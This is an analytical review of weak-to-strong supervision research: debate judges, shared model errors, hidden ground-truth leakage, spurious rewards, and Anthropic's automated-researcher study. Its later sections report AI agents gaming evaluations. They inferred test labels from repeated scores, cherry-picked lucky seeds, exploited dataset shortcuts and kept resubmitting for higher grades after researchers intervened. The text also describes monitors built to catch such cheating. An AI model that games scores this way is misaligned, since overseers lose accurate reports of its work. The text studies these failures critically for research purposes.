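The judge scored more than 42 points higher with the discussion. But the advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge the researchers examined adopted their answer 605 times out of 607. Repeating the better adviser's first answer would have scored slightly higher on average. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is largely insensitive to the judge, which they see as an advantage because it works with weak judges. Because of that insensitivity, the result is evidence for elicitation but gives very little support to the supervision claim.

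The debate score of 49.2% is also no better than chance. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which exactly one adviser was right, so picking an adviser at random would score 50%.

A judge could also follow whichever adviser sounds more confident. The judge wouldn't need to know the subject, and a program could apply the same rule to the advisers' stated confidence. The rule works only if advisers express more confidence when they are right. In Jiang and colleagues' discussions, the advisers often reported high confidence even when they switched to a wrong answer or refused to give one up.

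*Debate or Vote* (2025) studied groups of models that exchange arguments without a separate judge. It found that a majority vote taken before any discussion explained most of the improvement usually credited to debate. For one Qwen model, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single answer and 76.9% for a majority vote. If a weak judge only reported the winner of such a vote, the gain would come from self-consistency.

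Other systems explicitly use the vote this way. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checker that researches a sentence 50 times and takes the majority verdict. The system accepts that verdict if more than 62% of the valid verdicts agree. Otherwise, people decide. Only 280 of the 1,918 sentences went to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Overall accuracy was 89.3%, up from 87.7% for the AI alone.

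People contributed here, because they outperformed the AI on the cases they received. They did not review the other 1,638, because the AI agreed with itself on those. The published figures imply that it got about 125 of them wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried similar routing on a wider range of tasks and gained only 0.4 points, partly because their model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

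How the AI presents its help also affects whether people defer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always accept it. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and quotations avoided this and raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges who based their verdicts on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but this is weaker support because the samples were small. Judges can evaluate evidence for themselves, but the AI still chooses which evidence to show them.

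### When the judge and the advisers make the same mistakes

Even a judge who never defers can fail to catch an error if it would have made the same one. Agreement between two accurate models doesn't prove that they share errors, because they will often agree simply by being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* therefore introduces a measure called CAPA, which subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

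CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each 80% accurate on yes/no questions, with independent errors, would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, CAPA is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. (The full version uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.)

The paper tested nine AI judges with 39 other models and found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A judge may therefore reward an answer because the judge shares the misconception behind it.

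The problem may get worse as models improve. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The paper doesn't establish the cause of this correlation. If the trend continues, choosing a judge from another company will offer less protection than one might expect.

Adding more judges has the same limitation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of one model sampled repeatedly. On one benchmark, the correlation between jurors' errors was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. At correlations as high as Qwen3's, extra jurors add almost no information. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

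Shared errors are particularly damaging in debate because they can leave nobody to argue for the truth. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a critic that believed the same wrong answer would agree with it, and most of the critics' errors were endorsements of wrong answers. Assigning one debater the opposite side guarantees an argument, but that debater may not know why the answer is wrong. Jiang and colleagues' selection rule excluded shared errors from their test because one adviser always started with the right answer. In practice, an overseer would also face questions on which both advisers start out wrong, and couldn't identify those questions from the advisers' agreement.

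## Ground truth hidden in methods described as label-free

Some methods that need no weak labels still use correct answers. Researchers use the answers to decide when to stop training, which layer of the model to read or which run to report, and only rarely include them in the loss. The score then overstates what the method could do for an overseer who doesn't have the answers.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an exact condition for keeping hidden ground truth out of training. They studied reinforcement learning in which a coin toss decides each reward. They proved that if no training decision depends on the answer key, including decisions about when to stop and which run to keep, replacing the key with a different one leaves the probability of every training outcome unchanged. The same check works as a thought experiment for any method. If replacing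 the answer key with nonsense and rerunning the whole project could change the final model, the key was supplying supervision.

A method can meet this condition even if correct answers influenced how the dataset was built or appeared in the model's pretraining data, because the condition applies only after the questions and the starting model are fixed.

### When to stop training

Burns and colleagues say that stopping training when accuracy against ground truth peaks "cheats". On reward modelling, it added about 0.05 to PGR, a large gain given that plain fine-tuning recovers only about 0.1 on that task. On language tasks, the gain was 0.15, but only 0.10 compared with stopping at peak agreement with held-out weak labels, so about a third of it was available without ground truth.

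Burns and colleagues' main results don't depend on ground-truth early stopping. They used weak labels to decide when to stop the language runs, and didn't stop the chess and reward-modelling runs early. But they also show how much better ground-truth stopping can make results look. When they combined it with extra training on the text of the conversations, reward modelling went from their worst task to one competitive with the other two.

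Some of the apparent benefit of picking the best checkpoint by test score is luck. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and the test has 500 questions. If the checkpoints' errors were independent, the best score would be about 74% on average. With a gap of 25 points between supervisor and ceiling, that would add about 0.15 to PGR. Real checkpoints from one run give mostly the same answers, so the effect should be smaller, but it never lowers the score.

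An overseer can use weak labels to decide when to stop training, or fix the number of training steps in advance. If the overseer uses a few trusted labels to decide instead, the method isn't label-free, and a fair baseline would be allowed to train on the same labels.

### How many of the answers are true

Burns and colleagues kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers to each question in their language datasets. If more than 55% of a dataset still belonged to one class, they randomly dropped examples from that class until the two were equal. They balanced the test sets too. The auxiliary confidence loss relies on this balance when it rounds exactly half of each batch to "yes".

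Knowing the balance of true and false statements can greatly improve the accuracy of a model that ranks examples well but puts its cut-off in the wrong place. Suppose 50 of 100 statements are true, and 45 of those are in the top half of the student's ranking. If the student accepts its top 80 statements, of which 49 are true and 31 are false, its accuracy is 68%. Moving the cut-off to the middle raises this to 90% without teaching the student anything about any individual statement.

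The balancing step usually had little effect on the confidence loss, but it made a significant difference in a few settings. Simpler losses that reward confidence did badly on very unbalanced data or without the balancing step. The step can also do harm when its assumption is wrong. If only 10 of the 100 statements were true, the top half would include at least 40 false ones, so accepting it would limit accuracy to 60%.

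An overseer can fairly assume a rough base rate, since people often know how common something is before they can identify individual cases. Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the rate from the weak supervisor's predictions when the data isn't balanced, but the supervisor's errors can skew that estimate. If 10% of statements are true and the supervisor is right 70% of the time on both true and false statements, it will label 34% of them true. Correcting the estimate requires knowing the supervisor's accuracy, which people could measure on a small checked sample. Canavan and colleagues suggest rebalancing the training data using rough labels from a zero-shot prompt, though they warn that distracting features and unanswerable questions could spoil those labels too.

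A dataset of comparisons can be balanced without ground-truth labels. If the question is whether reply A is better than reply B, showing every pair in both orders guarantees that half the correct answers are "yes" (leaving ties aside).

A dataset with exactly one right and one wrong answer per question reveals more about the correct labels. Canavan and colleagues needed the answer key to filter their school maths problems this way. Comparing the two solutions is easier than judging one alone. If a model's scores for right and wrong solutions follow bell curves of equal width, a model that judges single solutions with 70% accuracy will pick the right one from a pair 77% of the time, and a model with 80% accuracy will do so 88% of the time.

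Someone checking one new solution has no such pair. A method can fairly use the rule that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right, because the rule holds for any dataset and allows both answers to be wrong.

### Which way a probe points and which layer it reads

Researchers usually decide which end of a contrast-consistent search (CCS) probe means "true" by checking which direction scores higher on labelled test data. This choice matters a lot when the probe is good. A probe with 71% accuracy would score 29% with the direction reversed, so choosing the direction at random would average 50%.

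Even a probe that guesses at random benefits, because the better of two chance scores is above 50%. Choosing the layer by test score raises the measured accuracy further. The table gives the expected accuracy of such probes, assuming their errors are independent across layers.

| Test questions | One probe, better direction | Best of 32 layers, better direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 54% | 62% |
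| 1,000 | 51% | 54% |

Neighbouring layers usually behave alike, so the real inflation should be smaller. Choosing the probe's direction again for every dataset is a larger danger, because it hides when a probe points the right way on one task and the wrong way on the next. An overseer would badly want to know about that failure.

Which method benefits also matters. Wen and colleagues gave this help to CCS, the rival to their own method, which made it harder for their method to win. Canavan and colleagues also used true labels to orient their probes, and they chose the layer on which CCS did best on unmodified maths problems. Most of the probes still failed, so the help makes the negative results more convincing.

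An overseer can have most of this information. They can use weak labels to determine the direction, and they could choose a layer using an easier task that they can check. But they can't choose either one by its score on the task they can't grade.

### Settings, prompts and lucky runs

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated their students against ground truth "many times while iterating on methods". They limited the effect on their results by holding out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. They tuned their methods' settings only on smaller models and eight of the 22 language datasets. The GPT-4 results are therefore less likely to reflect tuning than those for the smaller students.

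The choice of method is harder to make without ground truth. Their best results came from the confidence loss on language tasks, from a chain of intermediate-sized models on chess, and from extra training on conversation text for reward modelling. None of these methods worked consistently on all three. An overseer with a fourth task would have no ground-truth scores for choosing among them, so the best result in each setting overstates what to expect on a new one.

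Wen and colleagues were more careful with the main setting of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the weight on mutual predictability. They adjusted it using only the speed of the search, without looking at validation data. They worried that their results were "too good to be true", so to rule out an accidental leak, they copied the data into a new file without labels and reran the search. One of them also reproduced the findings on another model with separate code.

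Prompts can affect scores as much as training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to the questions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the model's default prompt. A researcher who tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score is using the answer key, even if every prompt looks harmless.

The same applies to picking the best of several runs. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, a model that started at 13.5% accuracy went through 16 training runs with random rewards. The average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run finished at 80.0%. The rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so finding that run would have required the answer key. Mao and colleagues often emphasise the best run in their charts, but they define what training can achieve by the average, which is the figure to rely on.

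An overseer can fairly average over runs, choose among them with weak labels, or tune settings on tasks that people can check, as long as those tasks exclude the final one. But unlimited access to exact test scores leaks the correct answers, because changing one answer and scoring again reveals whether the old answer was right. An automated researcher could exploit this deliberately.

### Test questions the model has already seen

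The pretraining data may also contain the test questions and their answers. This is a narrower problem than the pretraining leakage that Burns and colleagues worried about, in which a model learns the general skill from human text.

The clearest warning came from an experiment with deliberately bad rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on one set of maths problems and tested them on others, varying only what earned a reward. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500.

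| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly four fifths of the 27.1-point gain seen with majority voting, which leaves less than six points as evidence for the voting itself.

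The effect depended heavily on the model. Bad rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. The effect also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked whether the Qwen models' training data included the test problems. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word.

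| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It could hardly have inferred what many of them required without having seen the full problems before.

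This affects the evidence for training on majority votes. Zuo and colleagues' largest gains were for Qwen maths models on the three tests with the strongest signs of memorisation. When Shao and colleagues tried the method on ten models, it consistently helped the Qwen models but rarely the others. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zuo and colleagues also found a 15-point gain on MATH-500 for Llama 3.1 8B.

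Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave unstable results with little or no gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that contamination explains the success of bad rewards. That conclusion seems too strong, because the new problems were also long calculations with partial credit for near misses, so novelty was not their only difference from MATH-500.

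### What later work has settled

The disagreement is now mostly about what random rewards amplify. GRPO limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.5 can go beyond this limit in both directions, and random rewards then tend to pull it back. A token at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 to be pulled back down, which is impossible, so on balance it gets pushed up. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model already does with high probability.

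Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to models recalling memorised answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes them to memorisation. Shao and colleagues instead attribute them to the Qwen maths models' tendency to write Python code as they reason, without running it. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%, and training raised the share with code from 65% to over 90%.

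*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects the explanation based on the limit. It argues that random rewards do less damage to stronger models because they give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. It also argues that its training problems don't overlap with those used to train Qwen2.5-Math, but the concern about contamination is mainly about the test problems, so this doesn't answer it.

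Mao and colleagues provide the best evidence that random rewards can raise accuracy without contamination. They used newly generated word problems and checkpoints published from throughout OLMo-2's training. At one checkpoint, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points across eight runs, four of which finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. But across twelve checkpoints from the same late stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

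Mao and colleagues' experiments also count against explanations based only on current accuracy. When they trained an earlier and a later checkpoint on identical stored responses with identical random rewards, the later one gained more. They also replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The score on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Since there was no problem to solve during training, the model was probably learning how to respond to maths questions rather than how to do maths. They allow that it may just have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

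Much of what looks like elicitation may be a model adapting to a task's format, as with the randomly labelled examples in Shrivastava and colleagues' prompts. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models did far worse with the official chat template than without it, and that much of the gain from training only made up for that loss. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results. They argue that a model whose reasoning has improved through training should at least beat the untrained model with a good prompt.

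In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) still treat the cause of the gains as an open question, but they find agreement that tests older than the model can make any reward look useful. They recommend newer tests, a check for memorised questions, and comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone. They also report that 44 of the 46 studies that train a model include a Qwen model, so most of the evidence on label-free rewards comes at least partly from the model family with the best-documented problem.

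An overseer can't rely on memorised answers, because the most important questions have no published answers. Results on contaminated tests are therefore weak evidence of how a method would perform on those questions, however carefully the researchers kept labels out of training.

ICM is probably less exposed to contamination, because most of its experiments used Llama models. Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect Llama's pretraining data, but they point out that its zero-shot accuracy was close to chance on their benchmarks and that they had turned two of the benchmarks into true-or-false questions. The low accuracy is weak evidence, because a stray space in the prompts caused some of it. Contamination is less of a concern in their experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet, because the model's pretraining text did not include the data used to train the assistant.

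## Sorting the methods in Anthropic's automated-researcher study

In April 2026, an Anthropic Fellows study reported that AI agents had recovered 97% of the performance gap on a weak-to-strong task, compared with 23% for people. The agents could check their test scores as often as they liked, and their methods combined weak labels with confidence, consistency and the student's own representation. The score is evidence about supervision only if the weak labels contributed much to it, so it matters where each method used them.

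### Nine agents and one score

A team led by Jiaxin Wen, who had also led the work on Internal Coherence Maximization, ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as agents. Each agent could propose ideas, write code and train models in its own sandbox, and the agents shared their findings and code. The team fixed Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student, which were small enough that a training run took less than two hours. The study used three yes-or-no tasks.

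| Task | Question | Training and ordinary test data | Out-of-distribution test data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat preference | Is reply A better than reply B? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Maths | Is this solution correct? | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Code | Is this program correct? | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on chat preference:

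- training on the weak labels
- training only on the confident weak labels
- an unsupervised method that starts from the student's zero-shot answers
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge

Their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using the model's internals or reweighting the data. When agents were run without these directions, they soon converged on a few ideas, including self-training. Anthropic puts their final PGR at almost three times the human PGR, which is a large improvement but well short of 0.97.

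The sandboxes contained no labels for the training or test data. An agent could submit predictions to a scoring service any number of times and get a PGR back each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set "essentially" a validation set. All the chat PGRs below are therefore probably somewhat too high.

### Consistency search with an evolution strategy (0.93)

The highest-scoring method that Wen and colleagues describe starts with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a "truth" direction in a model's activations without using labels. The method trains a probe on each layer of the student and keeps the layer with the lowest loss, so it doesn't use test scores to choose a layer. It then uses the weak labels at three points.

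1. **The probe's sign.** CCS can't tell which end of its direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with the majority of the weak labels.
2. **The weights.** If the probe and the weak label agree on an example, the example gets a weight equal to the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, its weight drops to almost nothing.
3. **The warm-up.** The student trains for one pass on a sample that favours the heavily weighted examples, with the weak labels as targets.

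After that, the method stops using weak labels. It makes small random changes to the student's trainable weights, tries each change in both directions, and moves the weights towards whichever direction scores better on 200 unlabelled examples. This is the evolution strategy. The score it maximises, called fitness, rewards answers that are confident and don't depend on the order of the two replies:

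fitness = average of [1 − |p − (1 − p′)|] × |2p − 1|

Here p is the student's probability that the reply shown first is better, and p′ is the same probability after the two replies swap places. The table gives the fitness for one pair in which the better reply comes first in the original order.

| What the student does | p | p′ | Fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers the better reply in both orders | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
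| Prefers the worse reply in both orders | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Prefers whichever reply comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Can't decide | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The fitness penalises a real fault, since many models favour the first or second reply regardless of content. But it doesn't distinguish a good judge from a perfectly reversed one or one that always prefers the longer reply, so which of these the method produces depends on the warm-up.

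It is not entirely clear how much of the warm-up comes from the supervisor. The weighting nearly eliminates disagreements, so the remaining weak labels are mostly ones the probe would have given anyway. If coin tosses replaced all the weak labels, about half would match the probe, the weighting would keep mainly those, and the student would still learn the probe's answers. The sign would be wrong half the time, and in those cases the student would learn the reversed answers.

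This prediction is based on the pseudocode, and nobody seems to have tested it. If it is right, the method needs the supervisor for one yes-or-no answer, plus any accuracy gained by keeping only the examples on which the two sources agree. That gain can be substantial if the sources' errors are independent.

To produce its final predictions, the method averages the student's answers over both orders. For each example, it then drops the most extreme predictions from 16 training runs and combines the rest. Neither step uses labels.

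### Correcting labels with the student's prior (0.78)

The EM posterior method replaces each weak label with a corrected one, using expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit a model when some of the facts, here the true labels, are hidden. It first prompts the untrained student to choose the better reply, using several prompt templates and both reply orders. The average strength of the student's preference becomes the prior, the probability the method gives each answer before using the supervisor's labels.

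The method treats the weak labels as evidence and uses Bayes' rule to combine them with the prior. To do this, it estimates how often the supervisor picks "A" when A is better and how often it picks "A" when B is better, allowing both rates to vary from example to example.

Suppose the student's prior probability for A is 0.8 and the supervisor's label is B. If the method estimates that the supervisor is right 90% of the time on similar examples, the corrected label gives A a probability of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31, so it favors B. If the estimate is 55%, the corrected label gives A a probability of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.11) = 0.77, close to the student's prior. The student then trains on the corrected labels, the method re-estimates the supervisor's reliability using the trained student's predictions, and the cycle repeats once.

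The weak labels can therefore change individual answers, so the supervisor has more influence here than after the warm-up in the previous method. The method's weakness is its estimate of the supervisor's reliability, because without ground truth it can only compare the supervisor with the student.

A supervisor might pick the more helpful reply 70% of the time while the student confidently prefers longer replies, in a dataset where length is unrelated to helpfulness. The weak labels would then match the student's preferences about half the time. A simple version of the method, which assumes the same error rates for every example, would estimate that the supervisor is guessing, and the corrected labels would follow length. The method is a sensible way to recover an ability when the student's default concept is roughly right, but it steers a student poorly when that default is wrong, because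 it treats disagreement with the student as evidence that the supervisor is unreliable.

### Choosing weak labels by overlap density (0.75)

Overlap density leaves the weak labels as they are and trains on half of them. It represents each example by the untrained student's internal features, then adds up four signals:

- how well a simple classifier, trained on other examples, predicts the weak label from those features
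- how many of the example's nearest neighbours have the same weak label
- how close those neighbours are
- whether the supervisor is moderately sure, with a preferred confidence of about 0.89

The third signal uses no labels, and the other three depend on the supervisor's output. The method trains on the half of the examples with the highest totals, balanced between the two answers.

This method has a much better claim to be supervision than the other two because all the training labels come from the supervisor. The student's representation only influences which labels are kept.

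That influence helps with scattered errors. In the film-review example with three wrong labels in every group of ten paraphrases, each correctly labelled review shares its label with six of its nine neighbours, and each wrongly labelled one with only two. Selecting half the reviews by this signal alone would exclude every wrong label. Like other filters that compare neighbours, the signal can't help when whole groups are mislabelled.

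### The simpler methods and what their scores suggest

Wen and colleagues also describe two lower-scoring methods. The first, the MDL curriculum, is named after minimum description length, a principle that favours explanations that compress the data. It trains for two epochs on the half of the weak labels the supervisor is most confident about, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate. The second, epiplexity, has the student relabel each half of the data after training on the other half. It then measures how much the loss on each example falls during training and moves the least learnable labels towards 0.5.

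| Method | PGR | What the weak labels do | What else shapes the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCS and evolution strategy | 0.93 | Set the sign, help set the weights, act as warm-up targets | The student's probe, then label-free order consistency |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Serve as evidence for each corrected label | The student's prior, which also determines how reliable the supervisor looks |
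| Overlap density | 0.75 | Supply every target and most of the selection score | The student's features, which help select the labels |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Supply every target and set the order of training | The training schedule |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Train the student that relabels the data | The student's relabelling and its learning speed |

The method that ends with a label-free objective scored highest, but five methods that the researchers picked because they were interesting are too few to establish a trend.

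The MDL curriculum is in some ways the most puzzling entry. It uses only the weak labels and the supervisor's confidence, yet it scored 0.68 on a task where people who trained on confident weak labels got no more than 0.23. A better schedule could explain some of the gap, since training length affects how many errors a student copies. I suspect repeated scoring also explains some of it. Without a comparison that gives both methods the same number of tries, it is hard to say how much of the agents' advantage comes from their ideas.

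The label-free baseline has the same problem. The unsupervised method that people tuned also scored at most 0.23 on chat, but the gap between that and 0.93 doesn't show how much the supervisor contributed. A fair comparison would use a label-free method that the agents had tuned just as hard, such as CCS with the evolution strategy and a sign set by hand.

Wen and colleagues don't identify the method that reached 0.97. The headline result therefore can't join the table, although they have released the code.

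### The disqualified entries

On maths and code, the agents found high-scoring entries that had little to do with weak-to-strong training.

On the maths task, an agent replaced the supervisor's labels with the most frequent answer to each problem, which was often correct. Wen and colleagues class this as a pattern in the dataset, which distinguishes it from self-consistency.

The researchers took programs from several language models so that no single model's style would dominate. This was meant to prevent one shortcut, but it created another. An agent worked out how to group the programs by the model that had written them, and which groups contained more correct programs.

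**Running the code.** Agents wrote unit tests and ran the programs to see whether they worked. This is a good way to check code, but the labels came from running Claude's tests, and neither the supervisor nor the student contributed to them.

The agents also exploited the scoring service. Some tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Some used differences between scores to work out test labels. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and continued to use both methods.

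None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and their attempts to patch the environment led to new ones. Score-chasing seems to be common in this kind of work. Arcadia Impact, which also runs automated alignment research, describes similar behaviour in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. One of its agents decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries in a row to exploit the noise. In another run, where a language model graded a blog post, all the agents ended up resubmitting the same text hoping for a higher score, and they mostly kept trying to raise it after the researchers intervened.

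### Two reasons that draw different lines

Anthropic disqualified the shortcuts it found, but its post and the technical report give different reasons. Anthropic writes in the post that the agent on the maths task "skipped the teacher entirely", while Wen and colleagues write in the report that agents solved maths and code "without leveraging weak supervision or strong model latent capabilities at all".

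Taken as a rule, the company's reason excludes any method that doesn't use the weak labels. The report's reason excludes a method only if it uses neither the weak labels nor what the student knows. Both rules exclude the maths shortcut and running the code, but only the company's excludes label-free elicitation.

| Method | Uses weak labels | Uses what the student knows | Company post's reason | Technical report's reason |
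| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| CCS and evolution strategy, EM posterior, overlap density | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| The study's unsupervised baseline | No | Yes | Excluded | Allowed |
| Most frequent answer in the dataset | No | No | Excluded | Excluded |
| Running the code | No | No | Excluded | Excluded |

Neither the unsupervised baseline nor the maths shortcut uses the teacher. If that disqualified a method, the researchers would have had to reject the baseline, which is one of the four methods they tuned themselves. The report's rule fits how they ran the study, because they set out to consider ways of eliciting the strong model "with or without leveraging generalization".

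So the study tests the elicitation claim. Its rules would have allowed an agent to reach a PGR of 0.97 with a method that ignored the supervisor. A reader of the company post would probably expect such a method to be disallowed, since the post describes the weak model as a stand-in for humans and presents PGR as a measure of how well the student learned from the weak model's feedback.

Neither rule is strict enough for the supervision claim, because a method can use weak labels for something trivial. Grouping programs by author is an example. The report doesn't explain how the agent learned which groups were better, but the agent could have used weak labels to find out.

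Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 programs, with 70% correct in one and 30% in the other, and the supervisor is right about 60% of the programs in each. On average, it will label 540 programs correct in the better group and 460 in the worse one, so the weak labels almost certainly identify the better group. Accepting every program in that group and rejecting all the others is right 70% of the time. With a ceiling of 85%, PGR would be 0.4. Both rules allow this method because it uses the supervisor, even though it doesn't judge any program individually.

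A person has to decide where to draw this line, since the scoring service returns the same PGR either way. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, cite the study as an example of early automation, in which agents optimise an alignment metric and people judge whether the agents are gaming it. They warn that optimising research for human approval concentrates its errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. An entry that runs the code is easy to recognise, but it takes much more work to classify one that passes 16 models through a label-free objective after a brief warm-up on weak labels, and that entry raises the score just as well.

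### What carried over to other tasks

Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on chat preference and applied them to maths and code. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods.

| Method | Maths | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best method on chat preference | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Made matters worse |

This is the best evidence that the agents found something more general than quirks of the chat data. According to Anthropic, 0.47 on code was still double the human baseline. Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure to its heavy reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code than on maths. A method that relies heavily on those predictions mainly elicits what the student can already do, so it helps least where the student is unsure.

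The authorship shortcut is a reason for some caution about the code result. If style predicts correctness in this dataset, a student trained on weak labels could learn that connection even if nobody intended it to. A student trained on ground truth could learn it too, which would raise the ceiling.

The out-of-distribution tests did not expose the shortcuts, because high-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on those tests in both maths and code. This makes sense if the researchers built both sets of questions in the same way. The out-of-distribution programming problems were harder, but if the same language models wrote the candidate programs, the link between which model wrote a program and whether it is correct can still hold. The most frequent answer can likewise be a good guess on a different set of maths problems. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents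 develop methods on several domains and then testing them on entirely new datasets.

### Which method failed on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no significant improvement, according to both the company post and the technical report. The post calls it the agents' "most effective method", but the technical report calls it "one of" the top-performing ideas and identifies it as the EM posterior. The EM posterior scored 0.78 on chat, compared with 0.97 for the best method and 0.93 for CCS with the evolution strategy.

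The technical report is more likely to be right, because it names the method and explains how it failed. But the company's wording has spread. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the "winning method" had shown no effect in production, and gave the technical report's figure of 0.5 points for the improvement. Readers would conclude that a method with a PGR of 0.97 on small models had failed on a large one. If the technical report is correct, nobody has published a test of either the 0.97 or the 0.93 method on a production model.

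The experiment used a dataset of preferences about how helpful chat replies are. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the prior, because the base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels when they asked it to choose between A and B with a single token.

The method's arithmetic supports this explanation. With a prior of 0.5, Bayes' rule returns the weak label, only softened by the supervisor's estimated error rate. Training the student on these labels is close to plain fine-tuning, so it should perform about as well. The second method's failure on code looks like the same problem and may involve the same method, though the accounts don't name the second method.

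Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit the base model's preferences properly, and suggest letting it reason before it chooses. That could well work, but it would also make the result depend even more on the student's own judgement.

### Stricter rules in the follow-up

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 a different job, training small models to avoid problems such as deception and sycophancy. They used no weak supervisor and measured success on public benchmarks, so the results have no bearing on the supervision claim. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner had learned from the earlier shortcuts, and they wrote down in advance what would count as a valid method.

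A monitoring model reads the code before each run. It rejects methods that train on output from the agent or another frontier model, use benchmark data in any form, or generate data with a larger model. The agent that labelled programs with its own unit tests would probably have broken the rule against training on the agent's output. Another monitor compares the code with the agent's written description, and any later change to the code requires new approval. The operating system prevents the agents from accessing the held-out data.

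Anthropic later had Opus 4.8 search about 1,600 transcripts from the follow-up and found cheating attempts in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the search caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts still tend to appear in its written reasoning. This rate can't be compared directly with April because the researchers published no such rate then.

Taking the best of many noisy scores biases the result upward, even when cheating is prevented. Chen and colleagues say that their top result is the best of roughly 150 noisy ones and therefore too high. The version titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) also cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

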